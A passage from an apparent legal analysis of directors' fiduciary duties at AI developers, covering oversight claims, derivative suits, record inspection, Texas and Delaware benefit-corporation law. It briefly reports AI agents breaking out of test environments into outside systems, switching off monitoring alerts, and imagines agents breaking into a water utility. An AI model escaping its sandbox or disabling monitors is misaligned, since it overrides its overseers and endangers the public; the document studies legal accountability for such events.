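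The next question is whether the boards had a way of learning about the problem. OpenAI's board has a safety and security committee, so a plaintiff could hardly say that the directors had "utterly failed" to set up a system. The plaintiff might argue instead that the committee reviewed product releases but never the testing of unreleased models. If the minutes supported that argument, the case would resemble the first Boeing case. Otherwise the break-ins look more like the AmSouth fraud or Boeing's missing bolts, which happened despite a reporting system. Anthropic's misconfigured tests are the sort of operational error that can occur under a conscientious board.

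A claim that directors ignored red flags would depend on what they knew before July, which the public record doesn't show. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. The difference between ignoring and missing them could decide an oversight suit, because missing a warning is at most negligence. A plaintiff would also have to show that the signs reached the directors. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Bonta as writing that the company "disregarded red flags", but an engineer's disregard of a warning is not evidence of bad faith by the board.

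The gap between the two incident counts, 80 and 27, might help a plaintiff more than the break-ins themselves. If directors knew the larger number and let the company publish the smaller one, that would suggest a conscious decision to mislead, and SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the gap could have an innocent explanation, such as the counts using different definitions or covering different periods.

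Finally, the plaintiff would have to show that the company lost money. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of its unfair competition law. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would pay $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much higher, because courts can count violations by the number of people a company misled, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices.

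### Is the first break-in a warning about the next?

Directors can no longer say they weren't warned of this danger. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on July 21, and by the end of September the attorney general had opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company. Another break-in by agents during testing would involve much the same failure, so it would meet Zurn's similarity requirement from the second Boeing case.

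However, an incident that came to light after July would support a claim that the directors ignored the warning only if it happened after they knew about the problem and had time to act. California's complaint describes intrusions that OpenAI and others have identified since the attack, but some of these may have happened earlier.

The directors could also point to what the companies did in response. OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. Headwaters Wire reports that OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models from September 25 to October 1. Anthropic went further on internet access, suspending live access for all its internal evaluations, according to its October report on unintended actions by its models. Under Zurn's approach, efforts like these would probably defeat a claim of bad faith even if they did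 not work very well.

OpenAI's October disclosure about monitoring raises a more unusual problem. Boards depend on internal reports, and Delaware law assumes that those reports come from people. If AI agents can switch off the alerts, a month without alerts may mean either that nothing went wrong or that the monitoring failed. Directors who know this should ask how managers would tell the difference. A board that never asked would probably still have been careless rather than disloyal, but it would have a weaker excuse than it had in July.

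General warnings about AI are much less useful to plaintiffs. In November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX for an injunction under California's unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* collects statements by the companies and their leaders about the dangers of their technology. Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic incident.

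These statements would help establish that loss of control is a mission-critical risk at an AI developer, because the companies have said so themselves. They would do less to prove bad faith, because Zurn ruled that directors' knowledge of a general risk is not enough.

Suppose an AI company's agents break into a water utility in 2027, and the company has to pay for the damage. Its published framework says it will run dangerous tests only in isolated environments. If managers had told the board that these environments were ready, and the directors had reasonable grounds to believe them, an oversight claim would almost certainly fail. If managers had said the environments were unfinished, and the board had approved the tests anyway to keep a launch on schedule, the case would look more like *Brewer v. Turner*, the suit over Regions Bank. The plaintiff could plead a known violation of SB 53,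 a decision to tolerate it and a loss to the company. If the framework had made no such promise and no other law prohibited the tests, the same directors could defend their choice as a business risk.

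## Who can enforce these duties, and what stands in the way?

Stockholders can enforce directors' duties, but they must have owned shares at the right time, and they must find evidence of a breach and persuade a court to take the decision to sue away from the board. Members of the public cannot enforce the duties, even if a breach has injured them.

Suppose the AI company whose agents break into a water utility in 2027 is a conventional Delaware corporation listed on a stock exchange. Its directors knew that going ahead with the tests would break state law, and the break-in costs the company $2 billion. People who lost their water supply may be able to sue the company for their own losses. But the claim against the directors belongs to the company, and its board is unlikely to sue its own members. A stockholder can try to bring the claim on the company's behalf in a derivative suit.

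### Owning stock at the right time

A derivative plaintiff must have owned stock when the alleged wrong happened and must normally keep it until the case ends. This stops people from buying a share just to sue. A pension fund that has held 0.01% of the company's stock since before the tests would qualify, but a fund that bought in after the break-in would not. Neither would the utility's customers or an employee without stock. Future generations might bear much of the harm from a dangerous AI system, but nobody can bring a derivative suit on their behalf.

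AI companies often pay their staff partly in stock, so a safety researcher could sue as a stockholder. An employee who holds only stock options would have to exercise them first. Companies may also try to limit what staff can do with their shares. In *Keesling v. World Class Health, Inc*, Mitchell (2026) considered a company's argument that a former consultant had given up the right to inspect its records by signing a stock option agreement.

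### Getting the records

The pension fund next needs evidence of what the directors knew. Section 220 of the Delaware statute lets stockholders inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing they have a credible basis to suspect. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) describes inspection as a common first step toward a derivative suit and notes that courts had steadily widened the right beyond formal documents, such as board minutes, to include emails.

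Senate Bill 21, the 2025 law that relaxed the rules on conflicted deals, also narrowed section 220. The section now lists nine categories of records, including board minutes, materials that directors received "in connection with actions taken" by the board, and questionnaires about directors' independence. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) notes that informal emails are not on the list. A stockholder who wants anything else must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary. If a company has kept no minutes, however, a court can order it to produce their nearest equivalent.

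At an AI company, the most revealing evidence might be researchers' messages or test logs, which the list covers only if they went to the board. The phrase "actions taken" may create another gap. A company could argue that a safety report the directors received and ignored was not connected to any action, even though oversight claims are often about such inaction.

In *Moran v. Unation, Inc*, Wright (2025), a magistrate in the Court of Chancery, called the amendments perhaps the most sweeping since the legislature codified section 220 in 1967. Robert Moran, a former chief executive of the event-listings company Unation and its largest outside stockholder, won access to nearly all the records he wanted, including some beyond the statutory list. A large AI company would certainly defend such a case, but Unation did not, so the magistrate had to accept Moran's allegations as true.

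Courts have been strict about the form of stockholders' requests for company records but somewhat more flexible about evidence. Stockholders of FloSports, a sports streaming company, made three requests and lost in the Delaware Supreme Court. Their lawyer had emailed the first for an unnamed "group of investors", without an oath or proof that they owned stock, according to McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements*. In March 2026 the same court ruled in a case about Paramount that stockholders may rely on sufficiently reliable hearsay and, in exceptional circumstances, on evidence that emerged after their request, according to A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026). The vote was 3–2, according to Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Signals Flexibility in Section 220 Actions* (2026). That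 ruling could help investors in AI companies, who often learn about safety problems from anonymous sources in the press.

### Why the board usually decides whether to sue

The board manages a company's property, including its legal claims. A stockholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must therefore either ask the board to sue, which lawyers call making a demand, or show that asking would be futile. Plaintiffs rarely make a demand, because doing so concedes that the board is fit to decide, and courts then defer to the board if it refuses to sue.

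The current test for futility comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). The judge asks three questions about each member of the board at the time of the suit:

1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability for it?
3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

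If the answer to any question is yes for at least half of the directors, the stockholder can sue without asking the board.

The case began with a 2016 plan that would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell most of his Facebook stock and still control the company. Stockholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan shortly before trial. It had spent $21.8 million on its defense and paid another $68.7 million in the settlement, according to Goodwin's *United Food's “New” Delaware Demand Futility Test* (2021). A union pension fund then brought a derivative suit to make the directors repay those costs.

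Facebook had nine directors by then, so the fund needed to disqualify five. Facebook did not defend the impartiality of three of them, including Zuckerberg, so the fund needed two more. The fund argued that Peter Thiel was Zuckerberg's close friend and that Reed Hastings's company, Netflix, bought advertisements from Facebook. The court held that a friendship or business relationship disqualifies a director only if it is strong enough to affect the director's judgment. The fund had not shown that the advertisements mattered to Netflix, and it lost the case.

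The Delaware Supreme Court also ruled that carelessness does not make a demand futile if the charter exculpates directors for it, because they would not have to pay damages. It accepted that an independent board might reject a claim that would probably succeed if pursuing it would take too much of the company's time and money.

In the water utility example, suppose the board has nine members and all of them knowingly approved the illegal tests. The pension fund can probably show that asking the board to sue would be futile, since each director faces a real threat of liability. But if five resign after the break-in and independent directors replace them, the new majority can decide whether to sue. Replacing the directors responsible for an accident may improve safety, but it also makes it harder for stockholders to hold those directors liable.

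### From the motion to dismiss to a settlement

The directors will ask the court to dismiss the suit. An ordinary plaintiff can plead in fairly general terms, but a derivative plaintiff must plead particular facts showing that a demand on the board would be futile, and must do so before questioning any witnesses. If the suit survives the motion to dismiss, the fund can demand emails and testimony, a right the 2025 amendments did not change. But the fund needed the emails most when it was drafting its complaint, before it could demand them.

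Even then, the board can appoint a committee of independent directors to investigate the claims and ask the court to end the suit. If that fails, the parties usually settle. A judge must approve the terms, and stockholders can object to them. People injured by the company have no vote and no right to object unless they own stock.

### Who pays, and who receives the money

Directors seldom pay for a settlement themselves. Delaware lets a company indemnify directors who acted in good faith, which means covering their legal costs and, in suits by outsiders, what they owe. The company can usually advance their lawyers' fees during the case. But it cannot indemnify them for damages or a settlement in a derivative suit, because it would be paying itself. Directors' and officers' insurance covers those payments instead, and the company buys the policy, so its stockholders indirectly pay for it.

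Suppose insurers pay $150 million to settle the suit, and the court awards $30 million of it to the fund's lawyers. The company keeps the other $120 million, which is worth about $12,000 to the pension fund with its 0.01% stake. The households that lost their water receive nothing from this suit. Each investor has so little at stake that most derivative suits would not be brought without the prospect of lawyers' fees.

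When a company goes bankrupt, a trustee usually takes over its claims against its directors, and creditors are paid before stockholders. People with unpaid damages claims are creditors, so victims of an accident that ruined the company could gain from such a suit.

### Danger without a loss

A derivative suit for damages normally requires a loss to the company. Suppose the company had run the same illegal tests for three years, no agent had escaped, and the resulting model had earned it $4 billion. The directors would still have breached their duty of loyalty by knowingly breaking the law, but a court would have little or nothing to make them repay. The stockholders would have profited from the dangerous tests, and people outside the company who might want the tests stopped have no right to bring a derivative suit. Stockholders therefore usually sue for damages only after an accident or a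 large fine.

Stockholders have some options before then. They can inspect records if they have a credible basis to suspect wrongdoing, even if it has not yet harmed the company. They can also seek an injunction or the return of profits that a director made through disloyalty. These options help only if a stockholder outside the company learns of the danger.

Delay can also be an obstacle, because Delaware courts generally allow three years from the wrongful act to bring a claim for breach of fiduciary duty. They sometimes extend that period, such as when directors have concealed what they did. A decision in 2027 that leads to a disaster in 2035 might therefore leave stockholders with a large loss and no claim against the people who made the decision.

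### Choosing a friendlier law

A company can reduce these risks for its directors by reincorporating in another state. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 29* (2025) amended the state's business code in May 2025. The table compares the usual rules at a listed Delaware company with those at SpaceX, a Texas corporation.

| | Delaware | SpaceX, under Texas law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stock needed for a derivative suit | Any amount, except in certain suits against PBC directors | 3% of the outstanding shares, which stockholders can combine to reach |
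| What a plaintiff must prove to win damages from a director | Disloyalty or bad faith, if the charter has an exculpation clause | A breach involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers |
| Records available before a suit | Minutes and other listed documents; emails only if the stockholder proves a compelling need | No emails or texts, unless the message itself carried out a corporate action |
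| Class actions | Generally available | The bylaws prohibit them as far as the law permits |

Texas law also lets a listed company refuse a stockholder access to its records if it reasonably links the request to a derivative suit the stockholder is expected to bring. The stockholder can ask a court to overrule the refusal, but the rule deprives many plaintiffs of the usual way to prepare a complaint.

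The Texas standard still covers directors who knowingly break a safety law, as in the water utility example. It is less clear whether the standard covers a board that made no effort to monitor a danger. Delaware courts would call that bad faith, but a Texas plaintiff would have to show intentional misconduct. The statute also protects conflicted deals. If a controlling stockholder sold the company an overpriced asset, the stockholder might have to prove in Delaware that the deal was fair, whereas in Texas a plaintiff would have to prove that the directors who approved it had committed fraud or something similar.

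Nevada has a similar standard. Its statute presumes that directors and officers acted in good faith and on an informed basis. They owe damages only if a plaintiff rebuts that presumption and proves a breach involving intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. This protection applies without a charter provision and covers breaches of loyalty. But Nevada does not require a 3% stake to sue, so a small investor with strong evidence of lawbreaking would be better off suing a Nevada company than SpaceX.

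Companies adopted the Texas threshold quickly. Tesla (2025) put it in its bylaws on May 15, the day after the law took effect, and Southwest Airlines followed a day later. Vladimir Gusinsky, a Southwest shareholder, had already written to the board to complain about the end of free checked bags, and he sued in July. Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026) reports that he owned 100 of about 491 million shares. He would have needed nearly 15 million to meet the 3% threshold, and a federal judge dismissed the case in March 2026. According to the law firm Sidley, the judge held that the threshold also barred Gusinsky's claim that the directors had breached their duties by adopting it to protect themselves.

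The ruling matters for the suits over Musk's founding of xAI, which Tesla's bylaws require to be filed in Texas. The new threshold applies to any derivative suit filed after the Texas law took effect. If the pension funds sue again in Texas, they will probably need to hold 3% of Tesla's shares.

### SpaceX's terms

Shareholders would need 3% of SpaceX to bring a derivative suit, a stake worth about $53 billion according to the company's amended registration document, the *S-1/A*. Buyers in its planned $75 billion offering would have had to combine about 70% of the shares on sale to reach that threshold. Fortune (2026) concluded that only Musk would probably own enough to sue. A group of large early investors might also reach 3%, but they would have to agree to sue the person who controls the company.

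If one of SpaceX's AI models caused a disaster, the threshold would apply to any derivative suit claiming that the directors had ignored warnings. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* notes that a high threshold is especially useful to a company whose chief executive is often a defendant in such suits.

SpaceX also disclosed that Musk and some other directors may have no duty to offer it business opportunities. So if Musk founded another AI company, SpaceX's stockholders would have a much weaker claim than Tesla's stockholders had over xAI.

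SpaceX's bylaws require nearly all stockholder disputes, including claims under federal securities law, to go to the Texas Business Court, with arbitration as a fallback. They also waive jury trials. Delaware's Supreme Court has let companies direct some federal securities claims to federal courts since 2020, but SpaceX's terms go considerably further, according to The D&O Diary's *SpaceX's IPO Filing and the Expanding Use of Litigation Deterrence Provisions* (2026). Federal courts normally have exclusive jurisdiction over some of these claims, and SpaceX concedes that its position is "untested". Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reported that lawyers expect a challenge and think the ban on class actions could leave SpaceX facing an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

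A merger with Tesla would test these terms. Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reports that a SpaceX special committee is evaluating a combination and a Tesla special committee is exploring closer ties. If SpaceX overpaid for Tesla, the loss would be SpaceX's, so a shareholder suit over it would probably be derivative and require a 3% stake.

### Do the limits go too far?

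Supporters of the Texas law say it protects companies from nuisance suits, which plaintiffs file expecting companies to settle because fighting would cost more. The sponsor's statement in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) describes the aim as shielding directors from "frivolous suits". Supporters can point to Gusinsky, who had filed more than 30 earlier stockholder lawsuits, according to The Texas Lawbook. They also argue that directors who fear personal liability will avoid risks worth taking, and that investors who dislike SpaceX's terms need not buy its shares. Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) calls the criticism that SpaceX gives stockholders too little protection "not wrong" but "incomplete".

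The nuisance argument has some merit. The Facebook pension fund wanted to litigate again, at the other stockholders' expense, over a plan the company had already abandoned. But the Delaware courts stopped that suit by examining the fund's allegations. A 3% threshold depends only on how much stock the plaintiff owns, so it blocks strong and weak claims alike. A minimum holding of a few million dollars would also have stopped Gusinsky, without requiring anyone to assemble $53 billion in stock.

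The argument from investors' choice also barely applies to the public. Investors who expect weak legal rights can pay less for their shares, but people living near a water utility never agreed to those terms and get nothing in return. Directors of AI companies also may not need more encouragement to take risks when outsiders would bear much of the harm.

### What suits achieve without a judgment

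A suit can change a company even if no court decides whether the directors breached their duties. Facebook's stockholders got what they wanted when the company withdrew its plan to preserve Zuckerberg's control. The Caremark and Meta settlements led to new committees or policies. Such reforms may help the public as well as stockholders, though a company can adopt a policy without following it.

Litigation also makes facts public. Blue Bell's trial produced public testimony about the halted listeria tests, and the second Boeing opinion describes the missing bolts in detail. Regulators, journalists and customers can use this information even though they cannot bring a derivative suit. But companies can require stockholders to keep records obtained under section 220 confidential, and lawyers often file the most sensitive parts of a complaint under seal.

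Directors may also fear the embarrassment of testifying about what they ignored, especially if they want seats on other boards. Insurance does not protect them from that. But these benefits depend on lawyers having an incentive to bring the cases, and Texas has weakened that incentive. Under its 2025 law, courts can no longer order a company to pay the plaintiff's lawyers for obtaining extra disclosure to stockholders, however important the information is.

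## How does Delaware's benefit corporation statute change directors' duties?

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Directors of a conventional corporation may protect the public only as a way of helping stockholders, so the statute changes what directors should aim for and allows them to put safety ahead of profit. But it also makes their choices very hard to challenge, so hardly anyone can force them to prioritize safety.

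The statute became law in July 2013. *M&A Under Delaware's Public Benefit Corporation Statute* (Alexander, Hamermesh and colleagues, 2014) reports that seventeen businesses filed to become public benefit corporations (PBCs) on August 1, the day the statute took effect. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter (sections 361 to 368) adds to ordinary corporate law and mostly leaves it in place. PBC directors still owe duties of care and loyalty and may not knowingly cause the company to break the law.

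### The named benefit and the balance

Section 362 defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation that is meant to produce a public benefit and to operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner". Its charter must name at least one specific benefit. The benefit can be any positive effect, or any reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The statute's examples include educational, environmental, medical, scientific and technological effects. Making AI safer would qualify, but so would making it cheaper or using it to speed up research.

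Section 365(a) requires the board to manage the company in a way that balances the three interests, but the statute does not rank them, weight them or set a minimum for any of them.

The interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct are especially important at an AI developer, because directors must consider them no matter which public benefit the charter names. If a PBC's charter named only scientific discovery, and its new model could help criminals shut down hospital computers, the directors would still have to consider the patients' interests.

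In the earlier invented example, a release would gain the company $1 billion on average and cost society $7 billion. A conventional board that thought the release was good for the company could not refuse it only because of society's loss. PBC directors could refuse on that ground and record it in the minutes, or they could consider the same figures and approve the release.

### When courts must accept the directors' choice

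Under section 365(b), PBC directors are deemed to satisfy their fiduciary duties in a balancing decision if they are informed and disinterested and the decision is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition rules out only irrational decisions.

This protection is stronger than exculpation, which only spares directors from damages. If a decision satisfies section 365(b), there is no breach of duty for a court to remedy, even by an injunction.

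Under Section 365(b), directors also do not owe a person a duty merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. In the hospital example, the board must consider the patients, but the patients cannot sue the directors for giving their safety too little weight.

### Conflicts and damages

Under Section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision. Without this rule, a plaintiff could argue that directors with large holdings had a personal reason to choose profit over the mission, much as McRitchie argued about Mark Zuckerberg's shares in Meta. Stock still creates a conflict if it would do so at a conventional company, as preferred shares that are paid first when the company is sold might.

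The subsection also protects directors who have no conflict of interest but fail to balance the interests at all. Unless the charter says otherwise, their failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for purposes of exculpation and indemnification. This departs significantly from the Disney ruling, which held that consciously disregarding a known duty is bad faith. At a PBC with a standard exculpation clause and no such charter provision, disinterested directors who deliberately ignored the mission would apparently owe no damages. A court could still issue an injunction if their decision fell outside section 365(b).

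Section 365(c) applies only to the balancing requirement. Directors who knowingly let an AI company violate California's SB 53 would still breach their duty of loyalty, and oversight claims about legal compliance should work as they do at a conventional company. An oversight claim would be harder to bring against a PBC's board for never asking about a danger that involved no legal violation. The plaintiff could argue that public safety is part of the company's purpose and therefore mission-critical, but the directors would reply that they had at most failed to meet the balancing requirement, which section 365(c) excuses.

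### The report every two years

Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its stockholders at least once every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of people it affects. The report must give the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts about the results and an assessment of the company's success.

The board chooses both the objectives and the standards, so it can pick ones that are easy to meet. An AI developer could set the objective of testing every major model before release, and report complete success even if the tests found serious dangers and it released the models anyway. The statute does not require the company to publish the report or have it audited by an outsider, though the company's charter or bylaws can require both. The statute also sets no penalty for a late or poor report.

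Even so, stockholders can compare the report with the board's minutes. A board that reported careful attention to public safety but had never discussed it would have trouble explaining the discrepancy.

### Who can sue

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and section 367 requires them to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares when they file. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange and worth more than $100 million, shares worth $2 million are enough.

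At Anthropic's offer price of $83, a plaintiff would need 24,097 shares to meet the $2 million minimum. The number depends on the share price on the day of filing. If a disaster halved the price to $41.50, stockholders would need 48,193 shares to sue over the decision that led to it.

Most large investment funds could meet this threshold. A pension fund with 0.01% of a listed PBC worth $200 billion would own $20 million of stock, ten times the $2 million required. If the same company were private, the fund and any stockholders suing with it would need 2%, or $4 billion of stock. A stock exchange listing can therefore make the balancing requirement much easier to enforce.

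The ownership threshold applies only to suits over balancing, so a stockholder with a single share can still bring a derivative suit accusing a PBC's directors of self-dealing or knowingly breaking the law. A plaintiff in a balancing suit would usually have to seek an injunction rather than damages, since neglecting the mission may cost the company nothing or even make it richer. Few investors will pay for a lawsuit that would reduce the value of their shares if they won.

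### What the 2020 amendments changed

The Delaware General Assembly originally made it difficult for a conventional company to become a PBC. Its 2013 act, *Chapter 122*, required approval from holders of 90% of each class of the company's stock, including nonvoting stock. Stockholders who did not agree could demand an appraisal, in which a court determines the value of their shares and the company pays them that amount in cash. The legislature relaxed these rules in 2015, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and again in 2020 through *HB 341*.

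| | 2013 act | Just before the 2020 amendments | Since 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote to become a PBC | 90% of every class of stock | Two-thirds of the voting stock | Majority of the voting stock |
| Vote to stop being a PBC | Two-thirds of every class of stock | Two-thirds of the voting stock | Majority of the voting stock |
| Appraisal for stockholders who oppose becoming a PBC | Yes | Generally not at listed companies | No special right |
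| Disinterested failure to balance | The charter could provide that it was not bad faith | The same | Not bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise |
| Suits subject to the ownership threshold | Derivative suits | Derivative suits | Suits of any kind over balancing |

The 2020 amendments made the PBC form more attractive to companies that already had investors, but they also made the mission easier to abandon. Previously, stockholders with just over a third of the votes could stop a company from giving up PBC status. They now need half, unless the charter requires a supermajority to approve the change. The board must still propose the change, so directors who support the mission can refuse to put it to a vote.

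That refusal would be a balancing decision, and so would a decision to propose giving up benefit corporation status. Section 365(b) could therefore protect directors who recommend dropping the public benefit to increase investors' returns. After the company became a conventional corporation, its directors would have the usual duties, including the Revlon duty to seek the best price in a cash sale.

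### The MPower ruling

For thirteen years there was almost no case law on what PBC directors owe stockholders when they sell control of the company. The Court of Chancery addressed the question on July 29, 2026, in a case about MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students so they can study in the United States.

MPower's loan agreements required it to have at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and it had failed to raise money from new investors. Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, had already lent it nearly $109 million and owned 25.5% of its common stock. On January 30 they offered $20 million in new financing on condition that they could convert their existing loans into shares at $2.04 each.

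The price later rose to $2.25, but investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. At $2.25, $109 million of debt converts into about 48 million shares, compared with about 7 million at the 2021 price. The lenders would own nearly 85% of the company, and the other stockholders' stake would fall from 74.5% to about 15%.

The board approved the outline on January 31 but remained free to consider other offers. The two directors Tilden Park had chosen did not vote. A committee of three independent directors then hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, who looked for investors willing to put in as much money on terms that would dilute the other stockholders less. MPower's chief executive and its lawyer recommended a stockholder vote, and holders of more than half of the stock asked for one, but the committee approved the deal on March 28 without a stockholder vote. The final agreements provided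 a loan of about $28 million and gave the two lenders the right to appoint seven directors and veto major decisions.

Stockholders with nearly 30% of MPower's common stock sued the committee's members for breach of fiduciary duty, and the lenders for aiding them. Cook (2026) dismissed the case, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, and in doing so had to decide whether *Revlon* applies to a PBC.

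Vice Chancellor Cook found that Delaware's courts had been unclear about whether *Revlon* creates a standard of conduct or a standard of review. As a standard of conduct, it requires directors to get stockholders the best price. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance three interests, so they cannot make the best price their only goal. Cook therefore held that this part of *Revlon* does not apply to them.

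Under *Revlon* as a standard of review, judges apply enhanced scrutiny because directors selling a company may have motives of their own. A public benefit in the charter does not remove those motives. Cook suggested that courts might apply a modified test, "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, and ask whether the directors had balanced the three interests within a range of reasonableness. Because section 365(b) was enough to decide the case, the judge left open whether this test applies.

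The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested and that they could not show gross negligence. They complained that the financial adviser had not searched hard enough for a better deal. Cook replied that this concerned only the stockholders' financial interests, and that the complaint did not allege the committee had failed to inform itself about the other two interests. The deal was also not irrational, since MPower had received money it urgently needed. Cook compared this last condition to the test for waste, which plaintiffs rarely meet.

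The plaintiffs later argued that the committee had not balanced anything. They raised this only in a brief, without specific facts, and had never used section 220 to ask for MPower's records. The claim that the lenders had aided a breach also failed because, under section 365(b), the directors had not committed one.

The plaintiffs' concessions limit what we can learn from the case about stronger complaints. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) warns against treating the opinion as settled Delaware law and notes that Cook did not consider whether the lenders were controlling stockholders with duties of their own.

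Even if a later court adopts the modified test, it may have little effect. A decision that satisfies section 365(b) would still be protected, so the tougher review might matter mainly to whether the directors were "informed". Cook left that question open too. In a footnote, Cook quotes another approach that Alexander and colleagues had suggested. A court could ask whether the board had made reasonable efforts to maximize a sale's total value to stockholders and the public, but let the board decide how to divide that value between them.

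### The same protection for profit and for the mission

Section 365(b) protects directors whichever interest they favor. In MPower, the committee won because the plaintiffs had not pleaded facts that would defeat this protection. The court did not find that the committee had accepted the deal for the sake of students, or even that it had discussed them.

In the earlier example, two buyers make cash bids for an AI developer. One offers $201 billion and would release a dangerous model immediately, and the other offers $200 billion and would hold it back. *Revlon* directs a conventional board toward the higher bid. If the company is a PBC, an informed and disinterested board can accept the lower bid because it thinks the public's safety is worth the difference, but it can also accept the higher one. Stockholders who cared about the mission could sue if it did, but they would struggle to show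 that no sensible person would approve of taking an extra $1 billion.

A PBC's policy can therefore change completely without anyone breaching a duty. If new directors replace a cautious board and decide to release models faster, section 365(b) protects them just as it protected their predecessors. The power to appoint and remove directors is likely to affect safety more than the balancing requirement does.

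The MPower ruling may create another obstacle for stockholders who want more caution. According to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors*, the ruling requires plaintiffs, at least under enhanced scrutiny, to plead that directors were uninformed about all three interests. On that reading, a board that studied a model's likely revenue in detail but knew nothing about its dangers could count as informed. A later court would have good reason to reject that reading, because directors cannot weigh an interest they know nothing about.

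Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm, warns that public benefit corporation status is "not a free pass" and that directors should leave a clear record of having considered the relevant interests. Such a record would help a court tell whether the board actually balanced those interests or only justified its decision afterwards. But a few careful sentences in the minutes might be enough to defend a decision the directors made entirely for profit.

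### Is the form redundant?

One criticism of the statute is that directors did not need it. The business judgment rule already lets a conventional board delay a dangerous model if it honestly believes the delay will help the company in the long run. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes section 365(b) as functionally "a statutory business judgment rule", which lends some support to this criticism. Like the ordinary rule, the section protects informed and disinterested decisions unless they amount to waste.

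The criticism is largely right for most decisions about testing, spending and release dates, because a safety-minded board can nearly always find a business reason for caution that a court would not question.

The form matters more when a board sells the company for cash. In a 2014 article that Cook quotes, Leo Strine wrote that when *Revlon* applies, "Dollars for stockholders is the only end that may be considered". This rule favors buyers who do not share the company's mission. Suppose an AI developer earns $1 billion a year after spending $200 million on safety research that brings in no revenue. If buyers pay 20 times annual earnings, one that plans to continue the research can offer $20 billion, and one that plans to stop it can offer $24 billion. A conventional corporation's board must take the higher cash offer, which would probably end the safety research, but a PBC's board can accept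 the lower one.

The PBC form also protects directors who openly put the mission first. Newmark and Buckmaster lost the craigslist case partly because they admitted they were not trying to increase stockholder value. If craigslist had been a PBC with service to local communities as its named benefit, they could have given the same explanation without admitting a breach of duty. They might still have lost over the poison pill, because courts also apply enhanced scrutiny to takeover defenses, and the MPower ruling did not address how that test works at a PBC.

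Directors of a conventional company can avoid this problem by giving only business reasons, but they must believe those reasons. That is difficult when the company itself forecasts that caution will lose money. PBC directors can accept the forecast and still choose caution. Managers and lawyers can also give them frank advice about the public's interests without first presenting those interests as a benefit to stockholders.

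The 2025 amendments to section 144 may have narrowed the difference between benefit corporations and conventional companies in sales of control. Greco and Guarnera think the section can now protect such a sale at any Delaware company if disinterested directors approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. A conventional board that carelessly missed a slightly better offer might therefore be protected. But section 144 would not protect a conventional board that knowingly took $20 billion instead of $24 billion for the public's sake, because Delaware law does not treat that as good faith at a conventional company.

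## How do other social enterprise forms compare, and do they change conduct?

Like Delaware's, most other American benefit corporation laws tell directors to consider the public but leave enforcement almost entirely to stockholders, which is their main weakness. They differ more in what a company must disclose and how many votes it needs to drop the form. Britain's community interest company is much stricter, with a public regulator and limits on what investors can take out. There is little evidence that adopting one of the American forms changes how a company behaves.

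### The model law

B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies as socially responsible, developed a model benefit corporation law for states to copy. The Maryland General Assembly passed the first such statute, *Corporations* (2010), which took effect that October. Forty-two states and the District of Columbia now offer some version of the form, according to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026*.

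Every company under the model law must aim to benefit society and the environment as a whole, and must assess its performance against a standard developed by an independent organization. Directors must consider how their decisions affect stockholders, workers, customers, communities and the environment. *Benefit Corporations*, a textbook chapter, calls this a "softer command" than Delaware's requirement to balance interests. The difference probably matters little in court, since an informed board that discussed the public's interests could satisfy either rule.

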